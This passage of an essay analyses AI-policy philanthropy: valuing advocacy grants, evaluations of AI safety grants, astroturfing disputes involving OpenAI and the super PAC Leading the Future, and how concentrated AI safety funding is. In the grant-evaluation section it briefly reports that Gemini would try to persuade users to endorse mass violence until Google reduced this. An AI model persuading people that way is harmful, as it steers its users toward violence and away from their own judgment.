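A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the email would raise the 63 per cent to 87. But the nurses' account adds nothing if they are only repeating what the director told them. The starting belief matters too, since someone who began at 10 per cent would reach only 31 per cent after reading the email. Process tracing still depends on these judgements, but it requires evaluators to state them so that others can dispute them.

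### A guess of two percentage points

The usual way to estimate, before a campaign begins, whether it is likely to be worth the money is to multiply the expected rise in a bill's chance of passing by the value of the benefits the law would bring. If a $10 million campaign would raise the chance from 40 to 42 per cent, and the law would bring benefits worth $1 billion, the campaign's expected benefit is 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million.

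| Change in the bill's chance | Expected benefit | Per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point, through backlash | −$10 million | −$1.00 |
| Rises by 0.2 points | $2 million | $0.20 |
| Rises by 1 point | $10 million | $1.00 |
| Rises by 2 points | $20 million | $2.00 |
| Rises by 5 points | $50 million | $5.00 |

Sensible lobbyists could disagree about which row is right, and they couldn't settle it by looking at the vote. If a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 40 to 42 per cent, the bill is only 1.05 times as likely to pass, so its passage is almost no evidence that the campaign helped. A researcher would need about 9,500 bills with such a campaign and 9,500 similar bills without one to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

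The $1 billion is also a guess, and it assumes that the law would otherwise never pass. If the benefits are $50 million a year for 20 years and the legislature would have passed the bill four years later anyway, a successful campaign gains only four years of benefits, or $200 million. Two percentage points of that are worth $4 million, less than half of what the campaign cost. A funder can still use the calculation to rule out a campaign if no plausible guess makes it worth $10 million.

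### How often strong claims held up

Open Philanthropy's history-of-philanthropy project began in 2013 at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and paid historians to investigate celebrated successes. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had looked for research covering many philanthropic attempts to change policy and found none. He also noticed that the largest claims were generally the hardest to check (Karnofsky, *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*). Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies the funder commissioned, including ones on same-sex marriage, health reform and state tax credits.

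The claim that held up best was about a fairly technical law. Tamara Mann Tweel found that the Pew Charitable Trusts put the safety of the drug supply chain on Congress's agenda in 2011 and built the coalition that got a law passed in 2012. In *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Hassenfeld, 2015), Open Philanthropy said this generally matched its existing view of Pew, which it had granted $3 million for other work.

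Other claims held up only in part. In the 1980s, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Pew spent $25 million on 19 local coalitions that provided health care to homeless people, and Congress put the model into a 1987 law. Soskis called the programme's influence undeniable, but found that a separate campaign by advocates for the homeless had created the opportunity for it. Hassenfeld (2014), in *The First Case Study from Our History of Philanthropy Project*, noted that the story was more complex than a published list of philanthropic successes had suggested. The Clinton Foundation often gets credit for the entire fall in HIV drug prices, but Tweel credited the Clinton Health Access Initiative with only the last of three stages.

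Any one funder's part in health reform is hard to isolate. Soskis thinks this is a general problem, because more important laws attract more groups. The Pew case fits his view, since fewer organisations were competing for credit.

These six claims include those from the studies of marriage and state tax credits. One held up nearly whole, and the other five held up in reduced form, usually because other people had done much of the work. That is a respectable record, but we can infer little from it about how often advocacy grants succeed, because the project mostly chose well-known successes. Muehlhauser's *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017) began to correct this by including cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which became a large field.

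### Evaluations of AI policy grants

Much of the recent public evidence on AI policy grants consists of forecasts and grantees' own reports. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for published estimates of what AI safety charities achieve per dollar, and most replies explained why there were so few. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that a group close to one political party might lose much of its value after an election. A member of the funding platform Manifund said that large funders had little incentive to publish their analyses. By April 2026, Manifund had published an analysis of AI safety YouTube channels but planned no others.

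*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 post by an employee of the forecasting firm FutureSearch, estimates the effect of funding 18 AI safety proposals. The firm's AI forecaster compared the chance of a chosen outcome by the end of 2028 with and without a donor's grant. It estimated that $1 million for the campaign group ControlAI would raise the chance from 39 to 70 per cent that 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the United States would sign its statements. For PauseAI US, $450,000 would raise the chance from 7 to 15 per cent that ten members of Congress would sign its letter. Like the two percentage points above, these figures are guesses, and they concern signatures, which are much easier to get than laws. The gains also depend on how high the forecasters set each target, so they can't show which group would achieve more with a donor's money.

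Founders Pledge directed more than $1 million to five AI projects in the first half of 2026. Its report on these grants mostly explains what it hoped they would achieve, but it includes one measured result from earlier work by the research group FAR.AI. After FAR.AI disclosed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, Google cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points (Founders Pledge, 2026, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*). A specific disclosure followed by a specific response is fairly good evidence of influence, though Founders Pledge cited this result to justify a new $500,000 grant.

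Older evaluations have familiar weaknesses. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* found that every grantee had significantly increased its capacity, but it relied on the grantees' own reports from April 2023. In 2021 the Miami Foundation hired an outside firm, Caribou Digital, to evaluate the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. According to Granted AI, the evaluators reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews. They had to reconstruct the initiative's theory of change, which makes it harder to test whether the original plan worked.

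### What counting does to a coalition

Suppose Alder renews its grants on the basis of press mentions and bill sponsors. The law charities publish reports and get quoted, while the rural parents spend the year visiting families with bad wells and have nothing to enter on the form. Within a few years most of the money goes to the lawyers, although nobody at Alder decided that the parents mattered less. Walton lets grantees describe results that the numbers don't measure, but these descriptions don't directly affect its findings. FutureSearch left out proposals for community resources and public awareness because they didn't suit its chosen outcome.

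Counting grantees' meetings with legislators also gives coalition members a reason to compete. If a nurses' group introduces an anglers' group to a friendly senator, the anglers get credit for the meeting. Teles and Schmitt mention groups that train young advocates and then lose them to more prominent organisations, which looks like poor management on an evaluation form but helps the wider movement.

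Funders can measure some of what they would otherwise miss. Alder could ask how many of the anglers renew their dues, whether member groups call each other without being asked, and which groups legislators name unprompted. It could also tie fewer of its payments to evaluations. Atlantic paid Health Care for America Now up front instead of in instalments that depended on results, which made member groups more confident that the coalition would last.

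Founders Pledge's $301,600 grant to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, will be difficult to judge. It pays for coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Many of them had responded separately to Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model, and sometimes contradicted each other. Counting contradictory statements after the next big release would be easy, but it would reward groups for keeping quiet when they disagree.

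## Accusations of astroturfing in AI policy

Organisations that share a funder and repeat each other's arguments can look like a front, especially to their opponents. In 2025 and 2026, people on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation accused each other of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign created by one funder as the spontaneous work of independent groups or citizens.

### A test with four parts

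Plenty of honest campaigns depend on a rich backer, so an accusation of astroturfing needs more than the backer's name. Four questions help:

- Can the public, and any group invited to join, easily find out who is paying?
- Did the member groups exist, and hold this view, before the money arrived?
- Can members disagree with the payer openly and keep their place?
- What share of the budget comes from one source?

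A high share of funding from one foundation doesn't prove much on its own. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation supplied about two thirds of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' budget, but it did so openly. Hidden funding does the most harm when the supporters aren't real. If the Alder Foundation anonymously set up a website called Parents for Clean Wells that used stock photographs and had no parents involved, it would be inventing public support for the nitrate bill. If it secretly paid the bus fares of the real rural parents, it would be hiding something voters ought to know, but the parents' opinions would still be their own.

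Experiments in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), by Michael Pfau and colleagues, suggest that messages from groups whose names mask their corporate sponsors move opinion towards the sponsor's position, but that people think worse of the company once they learn it was behind them. *Poisoning the Well* (2023), by Edward Walker and Andrew Le, found that learning about a front group also lowered people's trust in other advocacy groups. Honest groups therefore have a reason to expose fake ones. A false accusation presumably does similar damage, which gives a group's opponents a reason to make one.

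### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The two organisations prepared to oppose each other in a ballot campaign but later became partners.

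On 1 April 2026, the San Francisco Standard reported that children's groups had lent their names to a coalition without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, summarizes the Standard's findings in detail, though he writes for a company that sells privacy software and has its own reasons to oppose age checks.

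| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, files a ballot measure to restore the protections in the vetoed bill. OpenAI responds with a rival measure. |
| 8 January 2026 | Three OpenAI lawyers form a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. |
| 9 January | OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reports that month that OpenAI has pledged $10 million to promote it. |
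| February | Emails to children's groups call the measure "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appears only in fine print on an attached flyer. The partners shelve the ballot measure and turn to the legislature. |
| March | New emails ask groups to endorse a list of principles, and even the fine print has gone. Critics of the ballot measure send OpenAI an open letter asking it to withdraw the measure fully. |
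| 17 March | The coalition makes its public debut with 14 member organisations. |
| 1 April | The Standard publishes its report. Two of the 14 members have resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. |

The coalition clearly fails on disclosure. Its home page and member list left out OpenAI, and a third member told the Standard that it first learned of the connection when the reporter called. The emails also named state legislators' offices as collaborators, but the legislators said they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill. Even people who knew of OpenAI's involvement could misunderstand it. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, although OpenAI's own lawyers had set it up.

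All of the coalition's money came from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that the amount is unclear because the $10 million pledge was for promoting the Act.

The accusation of astroturfing is weaker against the member groups, which were real organisations. The Standard described the coalition's principles as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so most members probably agreed with them already. Groups could also refuse to join, or leave, as two did. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, turned the coalition down after discovering OpenAI's role. It is much less clear that members had any say in what the coalition asked for.

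Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". The label seems right for the coalition but would be unfair to Common Sense Media, which had fought OpenAI over the same issue only months earlier. Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the Act itself, combining the two rival measures, and called the result the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country.

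OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. Its best defence is that its support for the Act was already public. The January announcement named the company in the headline, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, gave interviews about the partnership. Anyone who looked up the Act would have found OpenAI's involvement, but the director of a small parents' group who received an email crediting Common Sense had little reason to look it up.

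The open letter objected to the measure itself, not to whether OpenAI had disclosed its involvement. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write their own rules. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, so limits on lawsuits would have benefited the company.

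Zukas and Gizmodo also point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a leading role in another company that sells age verification, which the Act would have required. OpenAI should have disclosed that too. Neither article offers evidence that his role there was the motive, and heading off a stricter law is a simpler explanation.

### The charge against AI safety groups

Critics of AI regulation say that a few rich donors have manufactured public fear of AI. An early version of this charge followed a Politico report in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that selects and places the fellows.

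A senator with no technical staff may rely heavily on a free expert, and a funder that pays for the selection can influence which experts are available. That worry is reasonable, but the fellows worked for the legislators and did not pose as concerned voters, and Open Philanthropy had published its grants to Horizon. Funding the fellowships was a way to gain influence inside government, which can be objectionable without being astroturfing.

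In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on $1 billion of "propaganda money" from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced systems. She traced much of their money to a few donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a new map totalling $2.9 billion, and attributed about 71 per cent of it, or $2.1 billion, to Coefficient Giving.

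Totals like these mix research with campaigning. The earlier map included university laboratories and blogs as well as advocacy groups, and the $1 billion covered efforts to study existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) as well as to reduce it. A grant for a doctoral student to work out why a model misbehaves counts the same as a grant for a television advertisement. Supporting Sacks's claim would require separating out the money for public campaigns and finding the part whose source the campaigners had hidden, which nobody seems to have done.

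Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of Moskovitz's grantees. If those grantees had created the distrust, one would expect Americans to worry mainly about extinction. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the donors' movement behind much of this funding), told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs.

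*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses some organisations of surveying the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. If so, the donors' concerns may differ from the public's because campaigners chose more popular arguments. But testing messages is normal in advocacy, and the marriage campaign did it for years. It becomes dishonest when a group uses an argument it doesn't believe, and a critic would have to show that a particular group had done this.

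Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and wanted to realise the technology's benefits. AI safety groups also say that their funding is largely disclosed to the public. This is broadly true of foundation grants, although Coefficient Giving publishes only some of its own. It is less true of the newer political groups. Public First Action, which two former congressmen set up in 2025 to campaign for AI rules, is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors.

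Some of the field's main advocates held their views before the foundation money arrived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, started in 2000, about 15 years before Open Philanthropy began making AI grants. Fortune (2025) reported that the industry's new political committee would try to counter the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in AI, who can get attention without grants. Many smaller and newer groups might not exist without these donors, so they are weaker evidence of independent support.

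The groups also disagree in public. Some want a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy paid for technical research, including at AI companies. Some of the organisations that Future Matters coordinates contradicted each other over Claude Mythos, which would be unusual if they were all part of a single plot. But disagreements between groups don't show that a grantee can safely criticise its own funder, which is harder for outsiders to check.

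Weiss-Blatt's strongest point is that the funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. She concludes that the network is "top down" and not a grassroots movement, which fairly describes the money. Sacks did not show that the network also deceived people about where its money came from, as he needed to do.

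Supporters of regulation say that voters already agree with them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, polled the districts of two members of Congress who had drafted a bill to override state AI safety laws. Its newsletter *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbots and catastrophic risks. The poll deserves some suspicion because a campaign group ran it. The newsletter also cites better evidence of real opposition to part of the industry. In a vote in Monterey Park, California, 86 per cent backed a permanent ban on data centres. But people who vote against a data centre because of its noise or electricity use are not necessarily endorsing any AI safety group.

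### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to investigate who was funding some of its critics. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, was suing to stop OpenAI from turning into a more conventional business. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised the company, including Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief in the case supporting part of Musk's position, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog run by Tyler Johnston.

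Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, said it was reasonable to ask who was behind Encode after it joined the dispute. Johnston and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said Musk had not funded them. Calvin also said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees about a California AI safety bill.

Asking who funds a critic is fair, and the public should have known if Musk had secretly financed these groups. A list of major donors would have answered that question. Private messages about a bill would mostly reveal a political opponent's plans, with little about its funding. OpenAI was trying to soften the same bill by asking California to treat companies as compliant if they signed a similar code elsewhere or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In *OpenAI #14*, the blogger thezvi described this as asking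 the state to abdicate its responsibilities.

### Hidden accounts and a news site without reporters

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 and has raised more than $140 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Simply calling it astroturf would be wrong, because super PACs have to disclose their donors and this one openly represents the AI industry. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Unlike the super PAC, the offshoot doesn't have to disclose its donors.

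The more serious accusations concern work that didn't carry either group's name. In April 2026 Calvin received a request for comment from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston could not find a reporter by that name. For Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, he ran The Wire's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classed 69 per cent as fully AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

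The site's code was stronger evidence than the AI detectors, which can be wrong. It contained a form for giving an AI interviewer questions to ask and a button for generating a draft. The editing records were also public, and they showed that people took a median of 44 seconds to address the problems the AI reviewer had flagged in an article. The system had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

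Johnston found links between Acutus and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, is one of Leading the Future's two leaders. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that a vendor appeared to have used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. This reply confirms a connection but doesn't show who created the site or paid for it. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, some of it for drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. With that range of subjects, the site probably had several clients. PauseAI, which Acutus had attacked, nevertheless wrote that the trail appeared to lead to OpenAI.

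Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Altman's property. If Build American AI was behind the second account, this was worse than ordinary astroturfing, because it invented an extremist to discredit real opponents. The Tech Oversight Project said that Leading the Future had funded the accounts, but its summary of Lorenz and Johnston's reporting supports only the weaker claim that the accounts were tied to people connected to the committee.

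Paid influencers are easier to document. After a marketing agency offered Lorenz money to spread Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI, she found agencies offering $5,000 per TikTok video for the same purpose. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, usually without disclosing it. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but that isn't enough to link the group to all the other posts, some of which had ties to a different political non-profit.

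OpenAI says it has given no money to Leading the Future or Build American AI and doesn't direct their work, and that Brockman gave his $25 million personally. Some facts cast some doubt on that separation. Lehane helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he has no part in running it. In June 2026, Build American AI's director referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, and OpenAI again denied funding the group. According to Obsolete, a Washington policy strategist said that congressional offices routinely assume Leading the Future's wishes are OpenAI's.

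OpenAI and the committee sometimes want different things. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in October, the committee was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions while OpenAI's executives were calling more loudly for federal safety rules. The donation from Brockman, OpenAI's president, is good evidence of what he supports, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ordered the fake accounts or knew about them.

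Payment records could settle some of these accusations. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, has complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs that Leading the Future largely finances. The complaint alleges that they sent more than 90 per cent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, which hid the final recipients (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). Build American AI will have to list on its tax return any of its five best-paid contractors that receive more than $100,000, but its 2026 return may not appear until late 2027.

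## How concentrated AI safety funding is and what that risks

Critics who call the AI safety network top-down are right that a few funders supply most of its philanthropic money. The best public count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which Manifund updates regularly. Its edition of 1 November 2026 gives these figures:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
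| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
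| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and has only begun to make grants in this field. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also supports animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time evaluators. Lightcone Commons uses a similar method for several donors at once.

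Many of these numbers are guesses, as the bulletin acknowledges. One of the firmer ones is Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes.

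The 2025 figure for Coefficient is less certain. The bulletin adds up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people).

The table also leaves out governments, the AI companies' own research, and smaller funders such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025. It counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

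### Measuring the concentration

Coefficient gave 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share, so a field with one funder scores 1 and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.1. The score for 2025 was 0.54, of which Coefficient accounted for 0.52. This is slightly more concentrated than a field with two equal funders, which would score 0.5. On the expected figures for 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent and the score to 0.33, the same as for three equal funders.

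If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much, or another $409 million, to keep total funding the same. On the 2026 figures, they would have to give only 2.2 times as much, but that would be another $1 billion.

Correcting the inputs changes the results only slightly. With Coefficient's own figure for 2025, its share is 69 per cent and the field's score is 0.50. Astralis raised and spent about $30 million in its first 18 months, and counting all of that in 2025 would also reduce Coefficient's share to 69 per cent. The apparent improvement in 2026 is less certain because it depends on other funders' plans. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share for that year would be 62 per cent.

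A grantmaker can also distribute money from several donors, each of whom may use other grantmakers too. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If other donors also supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's AI safety funding, the couple supplied about 58 per cent of the field's money, while Coefficient's staff chose the recipients of 72 per cent. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, so some of the money outside Coefficient is his too.

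Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that more donors are joining Coefficient all the time. Each new donor makes the field less dependent on a single fortune but gives Coefficient's staff more influence.

### What one dominant funder can do to a field

A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. This makes approval faster. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. But it also lets one or two people decide whether an organisation survives, and hardly any other funder could replace the larger grants. Redwood Research, a technical lab, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. That is $35 million a year, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025.

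Long grants give organisations some protection because they leave time to look for another funder. They also encourage organisations to grow. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six.

A dominant funder's blind spots can become the whole field's blind spots. Coefficient tries to hedge against its own mistakes by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while others don't assume it will come so soon, but all the teams work for the same managers. Separate funders don't guarantee independent judgement either. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety, and the OpenAI Foundation has hired senior staff from both Schmidt and Coefficient.

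Small funders can still find groups that the largest funder hasn't. In August 2023, four people who make grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold. That calculation treats another funder's approval as profit, and Manifund was arguing for its own method. The example shows that a group could start without asking Coefficient, but not that Coefficient would have rejected Timaeus in 2023.

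Self-censorship is harder to document because it leaves no record. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs the fund has also said it doesn't want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

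Any funder may refuse to pay for speech it dislikes, and a ban on advocating violence is easy to defend, but the rule against inflaming debate is vaguer. A campaigner with 20 possible funders could ignore that rule, but one with only three would probably drop any slogan a funder might consider inflammatory.

### The collapse of the FTX Foundation

The field has already lost one large funder suddenly. The Future Fund, part of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, began supporting work on AI safety and other long-term risks in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Its closure also left a gap in nuclear funding.

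Grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover past payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several leading effective altruist projects, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The collapse also affected groups that had never taken FTX's money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) paused most new commitments in this area and said it would have to raise its standards because more organisations were competing for its grants. Nearly four years later, Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) described a movement still reckoning with its champion's downfall. The same month, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage".

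Losing Coefficient would probably be worse than losing the Future Fund. The Future Fund had operated for less than a year, so few organisations depended on it, and a larger funder remained after it closed. The nuclear field's loss of MacArthur is closer in scale, but MacArthur supplied at most about half of that field's money, and it gave notice and made final grants before leaving. Nothing suggests that Coefficient is about to fail or leave. The FTX case mainly shows how quickly a funder's troubles can spread to its grantees, including through the courts.

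### Would two large funders be better than one?

Lewars would rather have two funders of Coefficient's present size than one Coefficient twice as large. He judges concentration by whether a grantee could find another main funder if its present one withdrew, not by the number of funders, and he thinks many of Coefficient's grantees could not. A second large funder could support a good project that the first had misjudged, and a scandal at one would leave the other able to keep making grants. Funders could also specialise, since a $100,000 grant to a newcomer and a $100 million grant to an institution call for different procedures.

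Lewars's critics have a point about staff. Coefficient reports that staff time is the main thing holding it back, so a new funder would probably start by hiring away its staff. Lewars replies that philanthropy could recruit from outside the effective altruist world, including from the 260,000 or so aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That sounds right for work on malaria nets but less promising for judging research on deceptive AI models. He also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient's AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026, though it is too early to know how well it chose its grants.

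The most serious objection to having more funders is that a harmful project needs only one careless funder to back it. Suppose each funder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving such a project. With one funder the risk is 5 per cent, with two it is nearly 10, and with 14 it is 51. (Lewars expects fewer than 15 large funders.) But more funders also make good projects less likely to be missed. If each funder wrongly rejects 30 per cent of them, two funders will both reject only 9 per cent. Both calculations assume that funders decide independently, which they won't if they hire the same people and read the same reports.

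Lewars answers that a few funders who discuss their decisions can talk each other out of mistakes, while a lone funder has no equal to argue with. But consultation can also cause problems. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, then had to explain that those organisations could not veto grants. The head of the company that runs the fund admitted that the year's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators.

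Lewars is probably right about ordinary research and training, where a bad grant mostly wastes money. For the few projects that could do real damage, such as publishing a dangerous method, funders would need to agree beforehand to respect each other's objections. Lewars would gain if donors spread their money, as he acknowledges, because he runs an advisory firm and a fund.

### Money that depends on AI shares

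The argument matters more because much more money may be coming. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger discussed an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that AI wealth would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Most of it would come from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger said that if donors spent 10 per cent of that a year, it would be about $40 billion, as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend. That would still be a small part of American giving, which reached $617.2 billion in 2025 according to Fortune.

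The 10 per cent is an assumption, twice what the law requires a private foundation to pay out each year. At 5 per cent the yearly sum would be about $18.5 billion, or about $9 billion if the shares lost half their value. Only part of it would go to AI safety. Fortune, for example, describes dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to interest employees in factory farming as a cause.

Rao (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic was still preparing for its listing in mid-October. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Those pledges are not legally binding.

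In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money later from Good Ventures and other donors. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) acknowledges that much of that money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never appear. Coefficient is applying similar reasoning to AI safety, where it wants organisations to grow now so that they can use later donations well. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant over three years. If the new donors don't come, groups like Epoch will have much larger payrolls and the same main funder.

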